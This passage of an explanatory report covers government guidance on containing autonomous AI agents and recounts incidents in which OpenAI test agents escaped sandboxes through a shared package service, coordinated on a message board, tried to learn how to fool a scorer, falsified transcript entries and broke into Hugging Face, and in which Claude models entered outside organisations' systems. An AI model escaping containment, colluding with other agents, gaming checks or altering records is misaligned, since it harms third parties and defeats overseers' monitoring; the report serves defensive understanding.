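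The firm should also limit what an agent could do after escaping the sandbox. Kervin (2026), in *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines*, describes recent Canadian federal recommendations that also cover both restricting access and limiting the damage if something goes wrong. Much of the damage an escaped agent can do depends on its credentials.

### One identity for each agent

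The payments agent began work using the finance manager's login. If the accounting system records that she changed a supplier's details at 2 a.m., nobody can tell whether she or the agent did it. If the firm disables the login to stop the agent, it also locks her out, probably when it most needs her help.

The NCSC advises giving each agent a unique identity, distinct from human users and individual systems, with only the permissions its task requires. The firm can then see which agent acted and switch it off without affecting anyone else. This adds some administration, since each new account may need a licence and somebody has to close it when the project ends. From the identity alone, the firm can tell that the payments agent prepared a strange payment, but not whether the cause was a badly worded prompt, a mistake by the model or the small print on an invoice.

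### Credentials that expire quickly

The credentials the NCSC means include API keys, OAuth grants, SSH keys and authenticated sessions. An OAuth grant is a permission that lets one service act in another without the user's password, and an SSH key is a file that proves the right to log in to a remote computer. People easily forget authenticated sessions because no password is visible, but a browser that is already logged in to a bank can still be used to make a payment.

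The NCSC advises giving credentials the shortest viable lifetime where possible. Suppose a thief copies the agent's credential for the accounting system at a random moment in its life. The thief can use it for 45 days on average if it is valid for 90 days, but only seven and a half minutes if it is valid for 15 minutes. If the thief sells it to somebody who first tries it a day later, a 90-day credential has an 89 in 90 chance of still working, while a 15-minute credential will have expired.

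The difference matters most when nobody notices the theft right away. The firm can cancel a stolen 90-day credential once it learns of the theft, but if it takes three weeks to find out, the thief has had three weeks inside the accounting system. The 15-minute credential expires whether or not anyone has noticed. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's November guidance on testing AI agents, recommends credentials that are both short-lived and quick to revoke. Quick revocation is useful even for a 15-minute credential, because 15 minutes is a long time to wait once the firm knows about a theft.

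Short-lived credentials are much less effective against a thief who acts at once. A program that makes one request a second can make 900 in 15 minutes, which may be enough to copy every supplier's record. A thief who stays inside the sandbox can also take each new credential as it arrives. The firm gains little if the agent holds a permanent password for requesting new credentials, because the thief will take that instead.

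The agent needs 32 credentials over an eight-hour day, or 96 if it runs around the clock. If the service that issues them fails, the agent stops within 15 minutes, perhaps halfway through a batch. A firm that cannot make renewal reliable might sensibly choose credentials that last an hour, which is still 2,160 times shorter than 90 days.

### Credentials that the agent never sees

The NCSC also suggests using proxies that add credentials to requests without exposing them to the agent. The payments agent requests order 4471 without a credential. The proxy, which sits outside the sandbox, checks that the agent may read orders, adds the credential and forwards the request to the accounting system. The reply to the agent doesn't include the credential.

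An intruder who searches the sandbox finds no key to steal. The model cannot reveal a key in response to planted text, and no key appears in the task record, which the firm may keep for months and the model company may also hold.

The method prevents theft of a credential, but anyone who controls the agent can still misuse the access it gives by sending requests through the proxy, which will add the credential to them. The proxy therefore has to check what each request would do, and the account behind the credential should have few permissions in case the check is wrong. The proxy also becomes a valuable target because it holds the credentials for every service, and it usually has to read traffic that would otherwise be encrypted all the way to the accounting system.

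### What the payments agent can reach, before and after

After all these changes, the agent can reach much less than it could on the finance manager's computer:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | The manager's own computer | A virtual machine, rebuilt every day |
| Email | Her whole mailbox, with permission to send | Copies of the day's invoices; no mailbox |
| Files | Every folder she can open | The day's invoices and open orders |
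| Accounting system | Everything she can read or change, including suppliers' bank details | Permission to read orders and create draft payments |
| Bank | A logged-in session that can release payments | No connection; the clerk releases payments |
| Internet | Any website | The model service; the proxy holds other requests for approval |
| Office network | Other staff's computers and shared drives | The proxy only |
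| Credentials | Her saved passwords and a 90-day key | None in the sandbox; the proxy adds 15-minute credentials |

Each draft payment now contains a supplier number, an amount and an order number. The accounting system fills in the bank account from its own records, which the agent cannot change.

Suppose the invoice with the planted small print arrives again and the model follows every instruction in it. It cannot email the supplier list, because it has no mailbox and no supplier list. If it tries to put the day's orders into a web address, the proxy holds the request, and the clerk sees an unfamiliar site and refuses. The draft payment has no field for the new bank account. Because of these limits, the firm loses nothing.

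A forged invoice with a plausible amount may still get through. The money then goes to the real supplier, who may return it, but the firm has to notice the error. A dishonest supplier can exploit the same weakness by inflating its own invoices. The clerk or a fixed rule has to catch both kinds of invoice by comparing the amount with the order.

The agent is also less useful, because it can no longer reply to suppliers, chase missing invoices or update an account when a supplier really does change banks. If 12 invoices a day arrive as links and the clerk spends two minutes on each, the firm loses 24 minutes of the clerk's time a day. That seems worthwhile to remove the agent's access to the bank, though a firm that bought the agent mainly to write to suppliers might disagree.

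### Logs that an agent cannot rewrite

These limits won't prevent every failure, so the firm needs records of what the agent did. The NCSC advises organisations to make records available for analysis in near real time and afterwards. Turner lists the agent's transcripts and traces, and logs from the surrounding sandbox, including access logs, proxy activity and network traffic. A transcript contains the model's input and output text, while a trace typically records each step and tool call in order.

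The firm needs both kinds of record because a model's account of its work can be wrong. For example, the payments agent might report in its transcript that it matched an invoice to order 4471. If the proxy's log contains no request for that order, the agent never looked it up. The firm would have to compare the two records to discover the false report.

The transcript can also help show where an instruction came from. In the US agencies' terms, an agent's action counts as a control incident only if neither its operator nor an attacker directed it. A payment that the agent prepared unprompted would therefore be a control incident, while one that followed small print planted by an attacker would be the result of an attack. The two problems need different fixes, and without the text that the model read, the firm could only guess which had happened.

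The NCSC wants organisations to protect these logs and, where possible, make them immutable, so that nobody can alter or delete an entry. The proxy and the virtual machine's host should send records straight to a separate store, because an agent that writes its own log can leave things out. Immutability preserves false entries as well as true ones. It also creates a privacy problem, because the store fills with suppliers' emails and bank details that nobody can remove early. The firm should therefore decide in advance how long to keep them and who may read them.

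Records alone do not stop an agent, so the NCSC advises treating agents' activity much like users' activity and including it in security operations and incident response. Alerts will need adjusting, because a 3 a.m. login is suspicious for a clerk but not for an agent with permission to work overnight. For the payments agent, better triggers would be an attempt to open a supplier's bank details or 50 refused connections in an hour. NIST, NSA and CISA also treat validating and securing the monitors as a separate practice, since a lack of alerts can mean either that nothing is wrong or that a monitor has failed.

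### Activity that outsiders can trace

The NCSC encourages organisations to make autonomous activity easy for third parties to attribute, so that the people affected know whom to contact. An operator's logs do not help outsiders who receive odd requests on their websites. Hugging Face, for instance, did not know at first whose model had broken into its network.

Turner mentions two emerging approaches. One uses IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections on the internet) that support reverse lookups, so anyone who looks up the number gets a name, which could identify both the firm and its agent. The other adds identifying information to the agent's outbound communications. The payments agent's web requests could include the firm's name and a telephone number, and if the agent regained permission to send email, each email could include a note that an AI agent wrote it.

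The US agencies recommend channels for affected third parties to report incidents. These are useful only if someone responds, so a small firm could start with a monitored mailbox and someone with the authority to stop the agent.

Both approaches are cheap, but they reveal the agent to outsiders. Some websites will block it, and a criminal who learns that an agent reads the firm's invoices has reason to plant text in them. Both also work best when the agent makes an ordinary mistake from its usual address. If it gets out of its sandbox and acts from another computer, its traffic may carry no label. An attacker can also copy the firm's label onto their own traffic. A reverse lookup is harder to fake because whoever controls the address controls the record, so outsiders should trust it more than a name in a message.

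### Stopping an agent at once

The NCSC advises that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately. Turner reports that this may take more than stopping the AI process. The organisation should also be able to restrict network access quickly and interrupt communications between agents and the infrastructure that runs the model.

Suppose the clerk sees the payments agent creating hundreds of identical drafts and closes its window. The agent may have started sub-agents or scheduled a command for later, and these can keep running. Cutting the link to the model prevents new decisions, because each step of an agent's loop needs a reply from the model. Commands that are already running can continue without the model, but cutting the network stops one that is uploading files.

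At level 4 of the network scale, the agent's model is inside the sandbox. Cutting the outside network does not separate the model from the sandbox, so the operator has to stop the model directly instead. Whatever the arrangement, the switch should be somewhere the agent cannot reach.

The firm should revoke the agent's credentials at the same time and freeze its unreleased drafts. It should pause the virtual machine and keep a copy, because deleting it could destroy evidence missing from the logs. These steps do not recall a payment that the clerk has already released. The firm has to phone the bank for that, so the shutdown instructions should include the bank's number.

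How quickly an agent can be stopped also depends on people. If the agent takes one action every five seconds and the clerk needs ten minutes to notice an alert, find the instructions and get permission, the agent will have taken another 120 actions. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend defining responses to particular scenarios in advance and building the infrastructure to enforce them automatically. For example, the payments firm might halt the agent whenever it creates more than 20 drafts in a minute. Automatic halts will sometimes be wrong, and on a busy day a false alarm could leave half the invoices unprocessed. This is usually a nuisance for a payments firm, but abruptly stopping an agent that controls hospital equipment or a power supply could be dangerous. The operator would need a safe state for the equipment to return to.

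The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures, and the US agencies recommend drills. A first drill may well uncover a mundane problem, such as the only employee who can use the shutdown switch being on holiday.

Restarting an agent needs a separate decision from stopping it. The US agencies advise verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work, and AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its own incident until it had made such changes. The payments firm would have to find out why the agent created the drafts, check every payment since the last one it knows to be correct, and issue new credentials. Until then, the clerk can process the invoices by hand if somebody at the firm still knows how to do it.

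## The joint guidance of May 2026 and what August added

Much of the August advice has a precedent in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the joint guidance of 1 May 2026. Six agencies wrote it: the NCSC, its counterparts in Canada and New Zealand, the Australian Signals Directorate, and two American agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance was for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, and NSA (2026) encouraged defence organisations to adopt its measures too.

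### What the agencies mean by agentic AI

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners define an agentic AI system as one or more agents that rely on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. Unlike an ordinary system built on a language model, it can pursue an objective that leaves the details open, act autonomously and make long-term plans.

Much of the appeal of agents is that a manager can give them an objective without specifying every step, as ordinary software would require. But when the objective is underspecified, an agent told only to minimise a server's downtime might turn off security updates.

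The definition covers systems that run without continuous human intervention, from a simple office assistant to an agent that works alone for days. The NCSC's August advice is mainly about the second kind.

### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access. In the agencies' example, a company gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only once, at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", meaning a trusted program that an unauthorised person tricks into misusing its authority.

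Design and configuration risks come from how the organisation sets the system up. For example, a customer support agent includes a third-party scheduling component that received broad access at start-up. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on permission decisions it stored earlier, so nothing checks the new requests. Weak separation then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

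As an example of behaviour risks, the agencies imagine an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, although the insider is not in the IT group that should have this power. The example is odd because the agent does what it was asked to do, and the fault lies mostly in its permissions. The agencies' discussion of deception fits the category better. They warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown, or behave differently when it appears to be under evaluation.

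Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, so fixing any one agent would not remove them. For example, several agents pass a vague task back and forth, replanning each time, until the system runs short of resources. Some then begin to produce false output, which others accept as true, and one selects a malicious tool that feeds harmful instructions back into the system.

Accountability risks concern the difficulty of tracing errors after they occur. If several agents each make part of a decision to approve a payment and the payment is wrong, the organisation may be unable to tell which agent or design choice caused the error.

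The categories overlap, and the procurement case could fit at least three of them. They work better as prompts for threat modelling than as a way to classify incidents.

### Recommendations from design to operation

The agencies list more than 100 practices, with little indication of which to adopt first.

At the design stage, they want developers to give each agent its own cryptographic keys and to keep a registry of trusted agents. Other systems should refuse any agent not in the registry. Developers should also set a clear hierarchy of instructions, so that the operator's instructions take priority over text in an email, though this helps only if the model follows the hierarchy.

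Developers should then test agents in simulated environments, have specialists attack them, and keep a way to return to an earlier version that behaved well. Agents should use only approved versions of approved tools. The agencies also recommend plain, standardised tool descriptions, because agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions. An attacker could exploit this by publishing a tool with a more persuasive description, without having to break into any system.

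The agencies recommend deploying agents with little access and autonomy at first, then evaluating them continuously to decide whether to extend or withdraw that access and autonomy. They also recommend that agents, by default, stop and refer uncertain situations to a person.

Once the agent is in operation, people rather than the agent should decide which actions need approval. The agencies suggest requiring it for system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. Operators should also check whether an agent does what it says it will do.

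The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve them when the stakes are high. But agents built on the same model may miss the same problems, so three approvals could be little better than one. An operator who relies on this measure should at least use different models and give them different information.

### The NCSC's summary and the European standard

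The NCSC's *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026), a blog post of 15 May, condensed all this for a general audience. In the tagline, the NCSC advised readers to "make sure you can walk before you run." It recommended running small pilots with clearly defined tasks and using agents only for low-risk work. It also suggested asking whether the organisation needed AI at all, or could simplify the process, automate it in a less risky way or drop it. If two departments check the same invoice, for example, removing one check may save more time than automating both.

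People remain accountable for deploying an agent, for its access and safeguards, and for the consequences. Before connecting it to real systems, an organisation should decide who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The NCSC said that an organisation that cannot understand, monitor or contain an agent's actions should not deploy it. Taken literally, "understand" would rule out most agents, since the NCSC acknowledged in the same post that frontier models are notoriously hard to interpret. A workable reading is that the operator should be able to establish what the agent did and what it could do next, even if nobody can fully explain why the model chose a step.

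The post, as New Business reproduced it, ends with eight practices:

- give agents the least access they need, for the shortest time
- limit what they can reach, what they can do and when
- use temporary credentials
- choose secure default settings
- manage the risks of outside models, components and tools
- watch for unusual behaviour
- carry out threat modelling
- prepare for incidents, including loss of control

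The NCSC introduced this list by referring to EN 304 223, a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains 13 principles, which ETSI (2026) groups into five phases from secure design to secure end of life. The standard applies to AI systems in general, and none of its provisions mentions agents.

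The NCSC had helped to start the standard it was pointing readers to. The AI Standards Hub says the UK government developed a voluntary code of practice on AI security with input from the NCSC. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* set out the plan to submit that code to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. ETSI published a first version in April 2025 and the full European standard in December. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), the government will now update its code to match.

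Five of the eight practices have close counterparts in the standard, although Infosecurity Magazine presented all eight as defined by it. Under the standard, an AI system's permissions on other systems go no further than its function requires, and organisations analyse threats, secure their supply chains, keep and review logs, and maintain plans for incidents and recovery. The standard has no provision limiting how long a credential should last, a limit that matters more for an agent than for a chatbot with no access to other systems. It is also weaker on human oversight than a reader of the NCSC's post might expect, because it only recommends building in the capability for oversight ("should" in ETSI's terms), while it requires logging ("shall"). A supplier's claim to meet EN 304 223 is therefore useful evidence about its general security, but a buyer would still have to ask about the agent's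 credentials and who can intervene.

### What changed between May and August

The table compares the joint guidance with the August post.

| Measure | Joint guidance, May | NCSC post, August |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Increase it in stages | Decide how much the task needs and how much risk to accept |
| Human oversight | Approval for high-impact actions; live monitoring | Three levels of involvement; first experiments in office hours |
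| Instructions | Clear objectives and "do-not-do" rules | Red lines; repetition of instructions that compression could remove |
| Sandbox | For testing, and among the prerequisites in an appendix | For every agent, with several layers of isolation |
| Network | Human approval for outbound traffic where mistakes are costly | No access by default; a four-level scale; service-aware proxies |
| Computer | Separate areas for high-risk agents | A four-level scale, up to dedicated hardware |
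| Identity | Own cryptographic keys and a trusted registry | A unique identity for each agent |
| Credentials | Temporary, and issued when needed | Shortest viable lifetime; proxies that keep them from the agent |
| Outside tools | Approved tools and versions; checks on their origin | Part of threat modelling |
| Records | Agents cannot write to logs; independent monitors | Near-real-time access; immutable logs where possible |
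| Tracing by outsiders | No equivalent | Traceable addresses and labelled traffic |
| Stopping | Interruption, automatic limits on permissions, return to an earlier version | Immediate halt, including network and model connections |

The August advice repeats, with little change, the May guidance on least privilege, threat modelling, temporary credentials, monitoring and incident planning. An organisation that had acted on the May guidance would already have done much of what the August advice recommends.

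The August post is most specific about containment. In May the agencies recommended isolation and segmentation in general terms, so a firm could put its agent on a separate server, leave it with unrestricted internet access and believe it had complied. The network scale makes that belief harder to hold, because the firm would have to describe the same agent as level 1. A buyer can also compare two suppliers' levels. The scales have no rule for choosing a level, however. Neither Heaton nor Turner reports a minimum for any type of task, apart from the disconnected environment that the NCSC considers most robust for particularly high-risk work.

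The NCSC's clearest addition in August was advice on helping outsiders trace an agent that might affect them. In May the agencies had treated accountability as an internal matter, in which an organisation tries to find out which of its own agents made a mistake.

The August advice also makes some smaller additions for long, unsupervised runs. One is to repeat critical instructions, which addresses one cause of "goal drift". The May guidance includes a check for such drift, in which monitors compare an agent's current objectives with an approved version. Repetition may prevent drift, and the comparison may catch it if repetition fails.

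The May guidance is still more useful on other subjects. It covers identity in much more detail, including fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged action, and does the same for outside components, including malicious tools whose names resemble legitimate ones. It also covers groups of agents that trust each other too readily. Turner's detailed account of the August post contains little on any of these. A firm that runs several agents with tools from different suppliers would need both documents.

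### Low-risk tasks and highly autonomous agents

In the joint guidance, the agencies wrote that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which is hard to reconcile with the August post. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian directorate's cyber security centre, repeated the low-risk limit when it announced the guidance. In August, the NCSC discussed agents that make decisions in production environments with little or no human intervention, and gave advice for particularly high-risk activities. An organisation that strictly followed the May instruction would not use agents for such activities.

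Part of the conflict disappears because autonomy and risk are different. An agent that renames copies of 50,000 photographs overnight in a sealed virtual machine is highly autonomous, but the worst likely result is the loss of one night's work. An agent that asks a tired clerk to approve transfers of £1 million has little autonomy but carries a lot of risk.

The August measures can also reduce a task's risk enough to bring it within the May limit. The agencies advised classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The invoice agent's mistakes could be large and permanent when it could release payments, but now that it only prepares drafts, a clerk can delete a mistaken one.

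"Non-sensitive" is harder to apply. Invoices contain bank details, so a strict reading would bar even the restricted invoice agent and almost any agent that reads office email. The agencies probably did not intend this, because they also warned against giving agents broad access to sensitive data, a warning that would be unnecessary if agents never handled any. The NCSC's own summary kept the low-risk limit but ruled out only unrestricted access to sensitive data. That version is easier to follow and probably closer to what the agencies meant.

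Testers running cyber evaluations cannot keep to the May limit, because low-risk work would not show whether a model can take over a corporate network. The August post is more useful to them because it covers how to contain an agent that may do something dangerous. The May limit is still the better starting point for an ordinary business, and neither Turner nor Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC withdrew it.

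A business that keeps to the limit also has to make sure that its agent does. The agencies recommended controls to stop agents approved for low-risk tasks from moving into higher-risk activities by themselves. This means rating the risk of the agent's access as well as its task. For example, a hacking exercise against invented targets should not be rated low-risk if the agent can reach real ones.

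## OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a hacking exercise with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives existing software with a known weakness and has to exploit that weakness to retrieve a flag. OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards and ran each agent in a sandbox with no direct internet access. But the agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let the sandboxes reach a shared package service that was connected to the internet.

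The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet, then entered other organisations' systems. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, though Modal's own platform stayed secure. Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to part of the research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

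Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on general release. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) puts the internal model's share at about 95%. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

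### Six weeks of warnings

The trouble began in May, during training, when an agent that could not find a file it needed left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. Agents in other sandboxes found such notes and added their own, and soon they were using the service as a message board. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the internet access.

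On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert. The on-call staff correctly traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, in which agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network. The staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The run continued for another week, until the agents overloaded the package service, which failed on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and built a replacement. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

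OpenAI said the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance when they decided to restart. But one team had seen it in May, and the on-call staff had identified it in June. The leaders' repairs would have been reasonable for an ordinary server fault, but the agents had caused this one, and OpenAI put the same models back to work on the same kind of task with another shared service. OpenAI accepted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals should have led it to respond sooner.

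### Hugging Face finds the intrusion first

The agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion the following week, with the help of AI models that sort through its security alerts. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. During the investigation, commercial AI models unexpectedly refused to analyse the logs because their filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. Any organisation that expects to use AI in an emergency should check beforehand that its model will accept real attack logs.

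Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data.

OpenAI's security tool raised another alert on 19 July, almost eight days after the first commands ran at Hugging Face. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. It had already cancelled some of the credentials because the attacker had used them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called this his favourite detail of the timeline, since it was how OpenAI found out that it was responsible. OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July.

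### Whether the disclosures were publicity

Some people suspected that the incident was a marketing stunt, since a model that can break into another company sounds impressively powerful. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes this view and calls it ridiculous. (Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

The order of events is the best evidence against the claim that the attack was staged. Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI's admission and said that it did not know which model was behind it. Axios was already covering the attack on 20 July, in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Staging the attack would have required Hugging Face to mislead its users and law enforcement for another company's benefit. OpenAI has also faced consequences, including a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI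 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

More plausibly, the incident was real and OpenAI presented it flatteringly. Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" and said it underplayed how serious the matter was (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that it was a PR announcement first and an apology second. These critics have a point about the July announcement. In its headline, OpenAI said that the two companies "partner to address" a security incident, so a reader could easily miss that OpenAI's software had broken into Hugging Face.

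Hutchins also complained that OpenAI had not monitored its models closely enough to stop them. OpenAI's August report largely supports him. It discloses that staff investigated an alert in June and let the run continue, which a company interested only in good publicity would hardly have volunteered.

Wijk and colleagues' outside check on OpenAI's account is useful but limited. They took no payment and read about 1,300 agent transcripts, but OpenAI set the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to analyse the transcripts. Their remit did not include the quality of OpenAI's response. The evidence on how the agents behaved is therefore much stronger than the public evidence on how OpenAI's staff responded, most of which comes from OpenAI.

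### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to cheating that its training had rewarded. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more and more often during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The company says only that this may have contributed to the July attack, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

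OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent. Persistence helps with hard tasks, but an agent with an impossible task and a large budget has a long time to try things it should not do. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

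Some of the tasks probably could not be solved as intended. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. This is more than the 22% that no model had solved, perhaps because models had solved some of the impossible tasks by cheating.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts said that they wanted to steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. Their instructions required them to use the specified weakness, however, and many of them inferred that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

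Better protection for the answers would therefore not have removed the motive. Giving the agents an acceptable way to give up might have done more to reduce it. OpenAI now plans to reward models for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The NCSC's advice to tell an agent when it should stop and seek human approval serves a similar purpose, and an operator can follow it without retraining the model. It is unclear whether OpenAI had given its agents such an instruction, because its report omits the exact prompt, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

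The agents also influenced one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. In one case described by OpenAI, an agent wrote in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

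Some agents refused to take part, and one posted a message saying so. But Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it, so an operator could not have relied on the few that refused.

The May guidance suggested letting agents approve one another's actions when the stakes are moderate, and the "GO" message supports the doubts about doing so. The August measures mostly concern what a single agent can do and access, but these agents together did things they probably could not have done alone.

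### The shared package service

OpenAI already had some of the measures that the NCSC would recommend in August. It used sandboxes, blocked direct internet access and ran security monitoring. It had also tested the sandbox, but the tests did not reveal the previously unknown flaws that the agents later found.

The package service was the weak point because it linked the sandboxes to the internet and linked agents in different sandboxes to one another, when OpenAI meant to keep them apart. The NCSC's advice to separate agents from supporting infrastructure and to consider services that an agent can reach indirectly applies directly here. If OpenAI had given each run its own copy of the service, the agents would have had no shared place to leave notes. A single agent might still have escaped, but with much less help.

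Turner reports that the NCSC considers a disconnected environment, with tools downloaded beforehand, the most robust arrangement. It would very probably have prevented the break-in. OpenAI would have had to work out which packages 898 tasks might need, and an agent that lacked one might have failed for a reason unrelated to its skill. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a test that asks capable models to attack software. OpenAI has since removed the package service from that research environment and now requires virtual machines for high-risk code, with two separate layers of network controls.

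Many of the sandboxes also shared one login to the package service, contrary to the NCSC's advice that each agent should have its own identity. OpenAI removed this login from new runs after the July outage, but agents still regained internet access. Separate identities would have made it easier to tell which agent had done what, but would probably not have kept the agents in their sandboxes.

The models' usual instructions would have helped more. OpenAI later found that the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and surrounding program that ChatGPT's customers get. This measure is easy to apply, but the result also supports the NCSC's warning against relying on prompts alone, because even if the number of agents joining the attack had fallen from 700 to seven, those seven could still have done serious damage.

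### Monitoring without a decision to stop

OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these evaluations. The company says the current version of the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is believable because the agents often described openly what they were doing. But OpenAI tested the monitor on an incident it had already studied, and future incidents may look different.

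On 27 June the monitoring worked and the on-call staff understood what they were seeing, but the decision that followed was wrong. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. The minister Kanishka Narayan claimed that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents. That is reasonable for this incident if best practice includes stopping a run after a serious alert.

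OpenAI has since changed its rule. When its reasoning monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Responders now have to justify continuing rather than pausing. This rule would have given the staff on call in June a strong reason to stop the run, because they had established that the alert was real. The rule's effect still depends heavily on which alerts OpenAI classes as severe.

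On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. Agents had read the 956 secrets at 14:43, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. A pause at 12:33 would have protected them. OpenAI also took until 23 July to shut down the work it knew of that used the research model's family, and then found another version still running on 29 July. An organisation can shut down only the agents it knows about, so it needs an up-to-date list of what is running and where.

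The dates also give some support to the NCSC's suggestion of running first experiments in office hours. The June alert, the July outage, the first commands at Hugging Face and the 19 July alert all fell on weekends, and the 19 July alert came just after 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. However, OpenAI does not blame staffing. Some agents also ran for days at a time, so keeping to office hours would have meant pausing them every evening.

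### Records and traceability

In looking for ways to fool the scorer, the agents experimented with falsifying records of their own actions. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its scorers and monitors use. But Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 (about 7%) of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These entries were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. This is a good reason to follow the NCSC's advice to keep network and access logs, as well as transcripts, where agents cannot alter them.

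Clearer labels on the agents' traffic might have shortened the search for the attacker. Hugging Face's investigators found the name of OpenAI's package server, but a label with a contact address could have prompted a call to OpenAI several days earlier. Such a label would have worked only for traffic that came directly from OpenAI. The agents also attacked through the Modal customer's application, and those requests would have appeared to come from someone else.

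## Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its records for cases where Claude had reached the internet from a cyber evaluation that should have been sealed. It found signs of this the same day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By 24 July it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. On 27 July it notified Irregular, the company that had built the tests, and contacted the organisations. It published its findings on 30 July.

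The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and nobody at Anthropic noticed it for about three months. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to contact the third. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism is fair, because Anthropic already had the transcripts and found the incidents within two days once it looked.

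### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found the three incidents in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. Four of the six were repeats of one test, and in all four a model attacked the same company.

This rate can't be used to estimate how often an office agent will break into somebody's systems, because the model had instructions to attack something in every run. The rate may also be too low for a test with an open connection, because Anthropic included runs in which the model had no reason to look for a way out.

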